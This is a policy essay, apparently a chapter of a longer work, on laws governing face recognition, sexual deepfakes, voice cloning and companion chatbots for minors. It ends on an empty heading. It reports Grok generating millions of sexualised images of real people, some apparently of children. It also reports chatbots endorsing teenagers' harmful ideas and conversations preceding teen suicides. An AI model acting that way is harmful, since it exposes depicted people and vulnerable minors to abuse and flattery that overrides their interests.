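Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from websites and sold police a tool that takes a picture of a person and finds others of them. It had no way to ask everyone in the photographs for consent first.

The American Civil Liberties Union sued under the Illinois Act, and Clearview settled in May 2022 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed never to offer its database to most private companies and individuals in the United States, and not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, until 2027. The settlement went further than the Act, which exempts government agencies, but Clearview could still sell to federal agencies and to police in other states. Illinois residents who want Clearview to block their faces from searches have to send it a photograph.

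A second settlement, which a federal judge approved in March 2025, shows that money can be a poor remedy for this kind of harm. Clearview could not afford large damages, so it gave the people who sued a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million. They gain if Clearview grows, but that growth may mean more searches of their faces. More than 20 state attorneys general objected to the deal, partly because it did not require Clearview to change how it operates.

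European authorities had a stronger law but less power over Clearview. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total for breaking data protection law, but they have struggled to collect because it has no office in the EU. The AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping will be hard to enforce against Clearview for the same reason. Illinois's consent law had more effect on the company because an American court could enforce it.

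### City bans and the ways around them

Many American city bans also forbid officials to use information that someone else obtained with face recognition, but police have sometimes asked a neighbouring force to run the search. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco officers had done this at least five times since the 2019 ban, without getting a match. A police spokesman said the requests broke the city's rules. Police in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 searches by a nearby force.

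These are small numbers for several years of policing in large cities. They include only the requests that reporters found in records, so actual use after the bans may be higher, but nothing suggests that police carried on as before. However, the bans do little to deter violations. San Francisco's police department faced no consequences from the city.

New Orleans is an example of a more serious way around the rules. The city banned face recognition in 2020, then in 2022 allowed police to use it to look for suspects in violent crimes. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that a private organisation with more than 200 cameras had been sending officers live alerts for about two years, which the city's rules did not allow. Police had used the alerts in dozens of arrests before their chief paused the alerts. A ban that covered only the police department's own software would still let officers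 use alerts from private organisations.

Virginia also reversed course. In 2021 it prohibited local police from using face recognition without the legislature's approval, and a year later it gave them general permission, with conditions on accuracy and purpose. Concern about violent crime contributed to the changes in both places. There is little evidence on whether bans make crime worse. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) studied 268 American cities and linked police use of the technology to lower homicide rates, but cities that buy it may differ from the rest in other ways. In 2022, some of the same researchers linked its use to larger racial disparities in arrests.

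Since 2021, Portland, Oregon, has gone further than other cities by also banning private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, with exceptions such as unlocking one's own device. People can sue for $1,000 for each day of a violation. EFF supported the city's ban on government use but opposed the private one because it would stop a café owner from demonstrating the technology on a willing customer.

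Amazon's Ring doorbells have a feature called Familiar Faces, which tells owners who is at the door. Briefly's *Surveillance by default, consent by assumption* points out that it scans anyone who passes within range, whether or not they agreed. When Amazon launched the feature in December 2025, it left out Portland, which has a ban, and Illinois and Texas, which require consent, so both kinds of rule had the same result for a camera that faces the street.

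City bans also do not bind federal agents. In 2025 American immigration officers began using an app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a photograph taken on the street with government databases. According to an internal document published by the news site 404 Media, people could not refuse the scan, and the government would keep the pictures, including those of citizens, for 15 years. In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago sued, alleging that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. Illinois could not apply its own consent law, the strictest in the country, because that law does not cover government.

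A federal bill reintroduced in September 2026 would close this gap. Mills reports that it would stop federal agencies from acquiring such systems and withhold some grants from states that do not adopt matching bans.

### Conditions on live police searches

The EU's AI Act lets police use live face recognition in public for three purposes: finding missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking; preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and locating suspects in serious crimes that are listed in the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The country must first pass a law permitting the use. Police must look for specific people, limit the time and area, and get approval from a court or independent authority. In an emergency they may start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours and delete everything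 if it is refused.

London's rules are looser. The Met may search at crime hotspots, at major events and other sites that need protection, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be. Senior police officers, not a court, approve each deployment. In April 2026 the High Court held that this policy limited officers' discretion enough to be lawful. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, had not argued that the searches were disproportionate, and the court stressed that it was not judging the technology's merits. The ruling therefore supports the Met's approach less than the force's celebration suggests.

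Britain now plans a statute under which the Home Office proposes to allow searches only where officers believe wanted people could be present. It also proposes independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court order against a force that broke the rules. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would judge whether a use was effective, what "necessity" would mean and whether the watchdog would have enough money. A busy high street will nearly always contain someone the police might want, so the rule could permit almost any use unless the statute defines effectiveness and necessity narrowly.

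Europe's conditions also have gaps. They cover live searches, while searches of recordings fall under the lighter high-risk rules. In 2025 Hungary allowed police to use face recognition for minor offences, including attending a banned Pride march. Its government could argue that identifying marchers from recordings was not a "live" search. Police later said they would not fine participants, but the threat could have kept people away even if police scanned no one.

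Immigration checks are another gap in the ban, because the AI Act defines law enforcement in terms of crime. A system that looked for people without a valid visa might fall outside the ban, though data protection law would still apply. Britain's government has described plans for such searches, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). The3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, warns that mistakes in official records could get people wrongly flagged, which could happen even if the software matched the right face.

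### Shops and smart glasses

Shops use face recognition to spot people they have previously caught stealing or threatening staff. These shops cannot rely on consent, for the same reason the police cannot. A sign at the door also does not give someone who needs groceries much of a choice.

The Federal Trade Commission found that the face recognition system used by the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid produced thousands of false matches between 2012 and 2020, and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. In 2023 the company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for security.

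A better-run trial by the New Zealand grocery company Foodstuffs North Island had better results. In 2024 the company used face recognition in 25 supermarkets and limited its watchlists to people who had engaged in serious misconduct. The country's Privacy Commissioner (2025) reported about 226 million scans, 1,742 alerts and 1,208 confirmed matches. An evaluation commissioned by the company estimated that serious incidents fell by 16%. The Commissioner found the trial lawful, mainly because the stores deleted almost all scans within a minute and had staff check each alert.

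Australian decisions suggest that the legality of scanning shoppers' faces depends partly on the purpose. In 2025 the privacy regulator found that Kmart had acted unlawfully by scanning every customer in 28 stores to catch refund fraud. But in February 2026 a tribunal held that the hardware chain Bunnings could scan customers without consent to deal with serious crime and violence, although it had not informed them properly.

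Anyone wearing smart glasses can film the people around them. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to a public face search engine and found strangers' names and addresses in about a minute. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to build face recognition into the glasses. The wearer agrees to the company's terms, but a stranger on the same train does not, and may not notice the glasses.

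### Which uses a ban suits

A ban works better than a consent requirement for tools that let anyone identify a stranger, whether they search a scraped database or run on a pair of glasses. Valid consent is impossible to collect, stalkers have the most to gain, and most good uses have substitutes, such as asking someone's name. Authorities can stop companies from selling such a tool to millions of people, although they will not catch everyone who builds one at home. An inspector can test a product by pointing it at a volunteer who never enrolled and checking whether it identifies them.

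Glasses that recognise only people who have agreed are a harder case. They could help a blind wearer find friends, for example. They still have to scan everyone else, but strangers lose very little privacy if the scan never leaves the device and is deleted immediately. A lawmaker could permit this as a listed exception. But a software update could replace the list of friends with a list of everyone, and nobody looking at the glasses could tell.

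Police cannot rely on consent, so the choice is between a complete ban and a conditional one. The recent figures support a conditional ban for finding dangerous suspects and missing people, because alerts are rarely wrong and a complete ban would prevent some arrests for serious crimes. But police in London and Western Australia made their arrests under rules that let them approve their own searches. No published figures show how many of those arrests would still have happened under conditions as strict as the EU's.

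Even if face recognition makes few errors, a government could later use the same cameras to search for protesters or migrants. An inspector can't tell which watchlist a camera uses by looking at it, so misuse is hard to detect unless an outside body can examine the system. If courts and regulators can do so, a conditional ban keeps more of the technology's benefits. A complete ban is safer if they can't, or if the government controls them, because a working face recognition camera is then enough to show a violation, whatever watchlist it uses.

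Shops should also face conditions, and they have a weaker claim to exceptions than the police. Their staff write the watchlists, no court approves the search, and a mistake can keep someone out of the only nearby supermarket. The New Zealand results support allowing narrow watchlists for violence and serious theft under a regulator's supervision. They do not support scanning everyone to catch refund fraud or recognise valued customers, because shops can check receipts and offer opt-in loyalty cards instead.

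## Sexual deepfakes and cloned likenesses

People who make sexual deepfakes often know the person pictured, who may be a classmate, colleague or former partner. They could ask for permission but don't, because the person would refuse. The software company asks only its user whether that person consents, perhaps with a tick box. This kind of consent requirement stops almost nobody, because anyone who means harm will say yes.

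A film producer who wants to clone an actor's voice, by contrast, has to publish the result, so the actor will find out. It is safer for the producer to ask first.

### The maker, the platform and the tool

The law can punish the person who makes or shares an image, require platforms to remove it, or ban the tool that produced it.

Many countries punish sharing sexual deepfakes, and a growing number also punish making them. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026) compares these countries' laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly. In England and Wales, it is an offence to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent, and prosecutors do not have to prove a motive. South Korea punishes making a sexual deepfake with up to seven years in prison and possessing or watching one with up to three.

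These laws rightly depend on the consent of the person depicted, but police can act only after someone has made the image, and only if they can identify who made it. South Korean police reported catching 682 suspects in 2024, about 80% of them teenagers. A long maximum sentence may do little to deter a 15-year-old who thinks the picture is a joke, and classmates have usually seen it before the police get involved.

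Platform rules can limit how far an image spreads. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to manage such risks. However, Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that the Act covers an AI tool built into a social network but not a stand-alone app. Rules for the AI tools themselves can fill that gap. They also let an inspector act before a victim complains, which matters because many victims do not know an image exists.

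### Grok and the law that followed

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million and estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

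The estimate included people in swimwear and underwear, and the group did not check how many images started from a photograph of a real person. Euronews therefore overstated this evidence when it wrote of millions of "non-consensual sexually explicit images". The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) refers to thousands of nude images, a narrower category.

The restrictions X announced in January did not at first apply to Grok's built-in assistant, according to a Politico report cited in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss lists formal investigations by the European Commission, Ireland's data protection authority, and Britain's media and data protection regulators.

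The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on such tools. The Council and Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through Parliament, told Euronews that the amendments were an opportunity to close a perceived gap in the law. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

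### What the EU has banned since 2 December

Point (ba) of Article 5 covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's valid and explicit consent.

The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies to a provider whose system is intended to make such material or foreseeably does so without adequate safeguards. A system that is not intended for this is covered only if it produces the material reproducibly and without "significant technical modification". Its safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report.

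Deployers are liable only if they deliberately use a system to make banned images. Someone who designs furniture with a poorly protected image model does nothing wrong, and neither does a deployer whose system produces a banned image by accident.

The table applies point (ba) and the recitals that explain it to specific cases. Other laws may still apply where this one does not.

| Case | Prohibited? | Reason |
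|---|---|---|
| Selling an app that undresses people in photographs without checking their consent | Yes | This is its intended purpose |
| Making an existing nude photograph more explicit without consent | Yes | It increases exposure or changes the activity |
| Brightening an existing nude photograph | No | It does neither |
| A realistic picture of a colleague in a bikini | No | Intimate parts stay covered |
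| A nude picture of an invented adult | No | Nobody is identifiable |
| A cartoon of a naked politician | No | It is not realistic |
| A simulated medical image with the patient's consent | No | The person depicted agreed |

Going by the bikini example, the ban would not have covered many of the Grok pictures that led to it. Its boundary is clearer because an inspector can usually see whether intimate parts are exposed, but it leaves out other pictures that can humiliate people.

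Whether the ban applies to a general image model depends on what counts as adequate safeguards. The European Union expects safeguards to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Possible safeguards include removing sexual images from training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and results. The standard will rise as safeguards improve, so a model that complies this year might not next year. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

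This rule combines a ban on tools with a consent test for content. A company may sell a system that makes sexual images of real people only if it distributes the system in a way that allows "reliable collection and demonstration" of their consent. An adult performer could license a digital double, but an app that accepts any uploaded photograph would be illegal, even if some of its users had permission. An inspector would only need to find that the app never asks for proof of consent, and would not have to interview each person depicted.

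Fines may be too small to deter the worst sellers. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover. An app maker with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €140,000, while an order to withdraw the app could cost it more.

Some countries are not ready to give such orders. The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament named Belgium, Austria and Croatia as lacking a proper enforcement framework. These gaps matter most for stand-alone apps because, according to Cuatrecasas, only the Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems built into the largest platforms, including X.

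### Why children's images have no consent exception

A separate prohibition, point (bb), covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A child cannot validly consent to such material. Parents can agree to some uses of a child's data, but if they could agree to this one, an abusive parent could authorise the abuse.

Some AI-generated sexual images of children show no real child, so there is nobody to ask for consent, but they still do harm. The European Union argues that they risk normalising sexual violence against children. INHOPE, a network of hotlines that receive reports of this material, adds in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that they make it harder to identify victims. It also points out that banning the tools does not remove images already in circulation.

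A ban without a consent exception costs almost nothing in good uses, because the law still leaves room for authorised safety testing.

### Removal in the United States and action against tools in Britain

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal requirement. The Act does not ban making the images or selling the tools used to make them.

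An experiment from before the Act suggests that a legal duty to remove images can make a large difference. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-made nude images of invented women on X. They reported 25 as copyright violations, which American law already gave platforms a strong reason to remove, and X removed all of them within about a day. They reported the other 25 under X's policy on non-consensual nudity, and X removed none in three weeks. The sample was small and covered one platform, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

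Fast removal still leaves time for harm. In 48 hours a whole school can see a picture, and anyone who saves it can post an altered copy, which the victim then has to find and report separately.

Britain has also acted against the tools. In November 2025 its media regulator, Ofcom, fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 for lacking age checks, though the operator had by then blocked British visitors. The rule it enforced was meant to keep children away from pornography, so an adult who passed an age check could still have made fake nudes of anyone. The following month the government announced an offence of making or supplying nudification tools, which it pursued through the Crime and Policing Bill. This offence addresses harm to the person in the photograph, whatever the user's age.

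Evidence from elsewhere suggests that action against tools reduces supply without ending it:

- San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites in 2024, after they had received 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025, ten were offline or closed to Californians.
- The publication Indicator nevertheless counted 85 such sites in July 2025, with an average of 18.5 million visitors a month between them.
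- Meta sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025, alleging that it kept placing advertisements for such apps after Meta had removed earlier ones.

App stores are another place to intervene. Euronews reports 705 million downloads of "deepfake porn apps", which matches a January 2026 count by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group. The group found 102 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could produce nude images of people. Some were general picture editors or face-swapping apps, so the number of people who used them to make nude images is probably far lower than the number of downloads. Apple removed 28 of the apps after the report.

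App stores are often the main way users reach such apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. A determined user can still run a downloaded model at home, but a teenager acting on impulse may give up if the store has no such app. The South Korean figures suggest that teenagers are a large part of the problem. The surviving share e_h in the break-even test may therefore be well below 1 even though the technology remains available, but nobody has measured it yet.

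### Free expression and over-blocking

Minnesota's ban on nudification technology took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Grok's developer, xAI, sued, arguing that the law restricts constitutionally protected speech. The state replied that the law is narrowly tailored (Deccan Chronicle, *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban*, 2026). A district judge let the state enforce the law in September (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026), but an appeals court temporarily blocked it on 2 October (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

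Neither outcome settles whether such a ban is constitutional. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the district judge ruled mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm. It summarises the law as a ban on technology that generates a realistic intimate part not shown in the original image. Such a ban would stop adults from altering pictures of themselves in this way, which the EU rule permits. A consent exception therefore helps lawmakers as well as performers, because it removes one of the better arguments that a ban is too broad.

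EDRi and other European digital rights groups have different objections. In a joint analysis, they argue that the EU rule relies on a broad idea of intimacy and emphasises body parts and identifiability when the real issue is consent. They also fear that it will affect sex workers, researchers and security testers. The final text partly addresses these concerns by making the depicted person's consent decisive. Identifiability matters because an invented person cannot consent. Testers can also use pictures of volunteers.

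Over-blocking is the more serious objection. The law can impose a large fine on a provider for blocking too little, but it has no penalty for blocking too much. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day for pictures of people, and 1,000 of them are for banned images. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest will block 950 abusive requests and 9,990 lawful ones. The filter is still worthwhile if the harm from an average abusive image is more than about 10.5 times the value of an average lawful picture to the person who asked for it. That seems very likely, because a refused user can usually reword the request or go elsewhere, while a victim may live with the image for years.

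However, the average doesn't show who is harmed. If the filter keeps refusing breast cancer charities and adult performers, a small group loses a useful tool altogether. Regulators could require providers to measure wrongful refusals and let users appeal them.

Developers of open models face a further difficulty because they cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a research and advocacy group that supports the ban, asks for clear limits on liability where developers have taken reasonable precautions. The European Union partly agrees and requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. It is less clear where "significant technical modification" begins, and a small developer might withhold a useful model because of that uncertainty.

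The American takedown duty creates a similar imbalance. The Act shields platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith, but it gives the person who posted the material no formal way to object. American copyright law allows counter-notices, and X still removed images reported under it within about a day. Congress could therefore add a right to object without slowing removals much.

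### Voices and faces for hire

A producer who wants to clone a performer's voice or appearance knows whom to ask and has money to offer. Several American states have passed laws requiring consent for these clones, known as *digital replicas*. Since January 2025, a California law has made a contract clause unenforceable if it allows a replica to do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it.

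This would help the voice actor who recorded audiobooks, because the producer has to state the uses it wants. A 2024 agreement between the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and an advertising company goes further and requires the performer's consent for each advertisement.

Consent can screen well here because performers receive few requests, each is worth enough money to justify reading it, and unions can help them refuse. The finished film or advertisement is public, so the performer can discover a breach without an inspector, which keeps K low. A ban would also destroy a lot of value, since many performers want the income.

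Bargaining power still affects consent. A background actor who refuses a body scan may lose the day's work, like a job applicant who refuses an AI video interview. Video game performers struck for almost a year, until July 2025, largely to win protections over AI. An actor who licenses a clone cheaply may also reduce the work available to others who never agreed to anything, as Ana's sale of her data harmed Ben. Unlike individual consent, a collective agreement can set a minimum price.

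None of this stops a fraudster from cloning a stranger's voice to ask the stranger's parents for money. Consumer Reports found in 2025 that four of six voice-cloning products had no meaningful technical check that the speaker had agreed. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 lets people sue over unauthorised use of their voice and makes companies liable for supplying a tool whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas. Like the EU's rule on sexual images, it allows content made with consent and acts against tools built to produce it without consent.

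Consent checks need to be flexible enough for people with disabilities. In 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress whose illness had damaged her speech, addressed the House in an AI version of her former voice, built from old recordings. A tool that accepted only a newly spoken statement of consent would exclude people who can no longer speak. The law could let them prove consent in other ways, such as a signed form confirmed by a doctor or relative.

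## Companion chatbots for minors: parents' consent or prohibition

Unlike an actor who licenses a clone of her voice, a 13-year-old who wants to talk to a *companion chatbot* every night generally cannot give legally valid consent. A companion chatbot is a program that people use for a continuing personal relationship. Companies such as Character.AI and Replika sell chatbots for this purpose, but many people also treat general assistants such as ChatGPT as friends. Lawmakers can ask a parent to decide for the child, or forbid the chatbot or some of its features.

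### What a parent and a company would have to know

A parent's consent protects a child only if the parent knows about the chatbot, understands how it might behave and notices when something goes wrong. The company also has to know which users are children, or it will never ask their parents.

A parent can't preview a chatbot the way they can a film, because its conversations differ for every user and its behaviour may change after months of intimate talk or a software update. Reading the child's conversations would reveal some problems, but it might also stop a teenager from asking about things they cannot raise at home, such as their sexuality or a violent parent.

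A ban for minors and a parental consent requirement both depend on an age check. Suppose the check identifies a share a of the children who use a chatbot. A ban stops all of their uses, while a consent requirement stops only the uses that parents refuse. Let r_h be the share of harmful uses that parents refuse and r_b the share of benign ones. In the break-even test, a then cancels out, and the ban does better when

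**s·h·(1 − r_h) > (1 − s)·v·(1 − r_b)**

With the earlier numbers (s = 0.2, h = 20, v = 3), if parents refuse 20% of benign uses, the ban is better unless they refuse more than 52% of harmful ones. A bad age check weakens both rules, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer parental consent, assuming children evade both rules equally often. But a ban gives parents who approve of the chatbot a reason to help their child lie, while a consent requirement lets them allow it legally.

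### Parental consent under American privacy law

Since 2000, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) has required websites and apps to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The parent might sign a form, make a card payment or show identification. Services directed at children must always get consent, but other services need it only if they have "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13, which gives companies with a general audience a reason to avoid learning their users' ages.

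YouTube paid $170 million in 2019 to settle charges under this law. The Federal Trade Commission said YouTube had promoted itself to toy makers as a top destination for children while telling an advertising company that it had no users under 13.

Facebook avoided a requirement to get parents' consent by barring children under 13. boyd, Hargittai and colleagues (2011) surveyed about 1,000 American parents, and over half of those with a 12-year-old said the child had a Facebook account. Most of them had known when the child signed up. Many parents ignored the ban, and they never received the information a consent request would have given them.

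Apps made for children may often have broken the rules too. Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018) ran 5,855 popular free children's apps on Android phones and recorded what data they sent. Most were potentially in violation, mainly because their developers had built in software from other companies. About 19% collected personal data through software whose own terms prohibited its use in children's apps.

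Few parents use optional controls. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022. Snapchat's chief executive told the US Senate in 2024 that about 400,000 (2%) of its roughly 20 million American teenage users had linked their accounts to a parent's. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in 2025, but teenagers have to agree to link their account to a parent's and can later unlink it. The parent gets a notification if they do.

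These figures do not show what would happen under a real opt-in, where the child could not use the service until a parent agreed. The company might then get the child to keep asking the parent, much as American banks kept asking customers about overdrafts.

COPPA regulates data, so it also does little about what a chatbot tells a child. Since revising its rules in 2025, the Federal Trade Commission has expected companies to get separate consent from parents before giving children's data to others for training AI. A parent could agree to that without considering whether the chatbot might flirt with the child. COPPA does not protect anyone aged 13 to 17.

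### Harm and benefit so far

A survey by Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month (cited in Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). About a third of users found the conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends, and about a third had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. But 80% still spent more time with real friends.

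Yanes reports that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 in a study published in June by the research organisation RAND had turned to a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. In an earlier RAND survey, published in 2025, over 90% of those who had asked chatbots for mental health advice called the advice helpful. This is weak evidence of benefit, because a chatbot that agrees with everything can also feel helpful.

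Clark (2025) tested whether chatbots would disagree with a troubled teenager. He posed as three fictional adolescents and proposed six harmful ideas, such as dropping out of school, to ten therapy and companion bots. The bots endorsed the ideas in 19 of 60 cases, and none opposed all six. Newer models may do better, but the test shows why a parent might approve a chatbot that seems kind but is unsafe.

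The worst reported cases involve suicide. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and Adam Raine, aged 16, died in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. Both families sued. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to children and deception of adults. These cases, like the suicides of adults who had confided in chatbots, do not show how often chatbots contribute to a death or prevent one.

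There appears to be no long randomised trial of companion chatbots among minors. The share of harmful uses s and the benefit v are therefore uncertain, and so is any claim that children would be better off without these products. Character.AI nonetheless stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.

### New York's twelve forbidden features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It forbids certain design features rather than chatbots themselves. The table paraphrases the list of forbidden features in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and adds the evidence an inspector would probably need.

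| Point | What the chatbot may not do with a minor | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Suggest that it is a human or living character, real or fictional, or has human emotions | Test conversation |
| (b) | State or imply a personal or professional relationship, or a role of authority | Test conversation |
| (c) | Present output as its own opinions or make emotional appeals | Test conversation, some judgement |
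| (d) | Flatter the user or be sycophantic | Test conversation, much judgement |
| (e) | Raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response | Test conversation, some judgement |
| (f) | Use health or personal information from an earlier session or from over 12 hours ago | Two sessions |
| (g) | Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | Test conversation |
| (h) | Simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general lists | Depends on the regulations |
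| (i) | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Repeated tests |
| (j) | Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults | Repeated tests |
| (k) | Put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | Tests and company records |
| (l) | Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child abuse material | Repeated tests |

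An inspector can check for most of these features by posing as a 14-year-old, without finding out what any parent knew. But some of the law's terms are vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

#### Who the law covers

The New York law covers any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, even if it isn't sold as a companion. It exempts customer service bots and tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts a business's internal systems.

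A company may offer the listed features only after it determines, by a permitted method, that the user is not a minor. Until detailed regulations apply, it may accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the data immediately after the check, unless another law requires it to keep them.

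This largely closes the gap in COPPA. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, notes that most companion-bot laws protect minors only if the operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18, whereas New York effectively requires operators to check users' ages.

This duty can work alongside a definition of minors based on "actual knowledge", although the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to the combination in an earlier version of the bill. A company has to check everyone it offers the features to, but if a 16-year-old passes a permitted check and the company does not learn their real age, it has probably not broken the law. That protects careful companies but leaves children who fool the check unprotected.

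The law makes no exception when parents consent. It also voids any contract term that waives a company's liability, so a consent form would not protect the company. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, repayment of profits and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The bill as introduced would also have let individuals sue, according to BillTrack50, but the final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

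#### What children may lose

Some forbidden features are useful. Read literally, point (a) would stop a chatbot from playing a waiter to help a pupil practise Spanish, and point (f) would stop a general assistant from remembering that a pupil has dyslexia. A tutoring chatbot that could discuss only maths might qualify for the exemption for research or technical assistance, though the law does not mention tutoring.

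The Business Council argued that pupils from poorer families would lose most, because they use AI tools in place of private tutors. Companies could keep offering those tools to minors with the listed features removed. How much these pupils lose therefore depends on whether companies build a version for minors or block minors altogether. Blocking them would turn the ban on features into a ban on the whole service.

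### What other states and Congress have chosen

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared the laws that states had passed by September in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The New York law they included is an older one. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

Most of these laws require companies to take reasonable steps to avoid harm instead of forbidding a result. Connecticut's comes closest to a ban. It prohibits companies from offering a companion bot to minors if they could reasonably foresee that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Like other bans based on what a system can do, this one could cover most general-purpose chatbots, so its effect will depend on how strictly the state interprets "foreseeable". Colorado requires companies to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable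 methods, and Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk of access to sexual content.

Another California law, added in September 2026, requires developers to assess their chatbots' risks to children every year, publish the results and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Levy adds that developers must show how they tried to eliminate the risks. These requirements could produce the evidence that lawmakers now lack, but an audit checks whether a company followed the law, and children may be unsafe even when it did.

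Several bills are before Congress. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, change privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. A year later, Levy still said Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

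| Law or bill | Main rule | Type |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 state laws | Tell users that they are talking to AI | Disclosure |
| All 12 state laws | Detect suicidal messages and refer users to help | Design duty |
| Ten of them (not New York or Rhode Island) | Extra protection for minors, generally including parental controls | Mostly design duty |
| Connecticut, one of the ten | No bots for minors that are foreseeably capable of listed harms | Ban by capability |
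| New York, October 2026 | No listed features for minors or unchecked users | Ban by design feature |
| California, September 2026 | Published risk assessments and independent audits | Design duty and disclosure |
| CHATBOT Act (bill) | Tools for parents to limit use | Parental control |
| GUARD Act (bill) | No AI companions for minors | Ban by type of user |

Nothing on this list requires parental consent in the strict sense, where a child may not start using a chatbot until a parent agrees. The parental controls in the state laws let parents manage privacy and screen time, but a parent who does not know about the chatbot will not use them.

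### Australia's minimum age for social media

The closest large test of a ban for minors is Australia's social media law. Since 10 December 2025, it has required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account, even with a parent's consent. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Shuts 550,000 Accounts on Australia’s Kids Social Media Ban* (2026) gives the maximum fine as A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. The law does not forbid children to watch videos or read posts without an account.

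#### Millions of accounts, far fewer children

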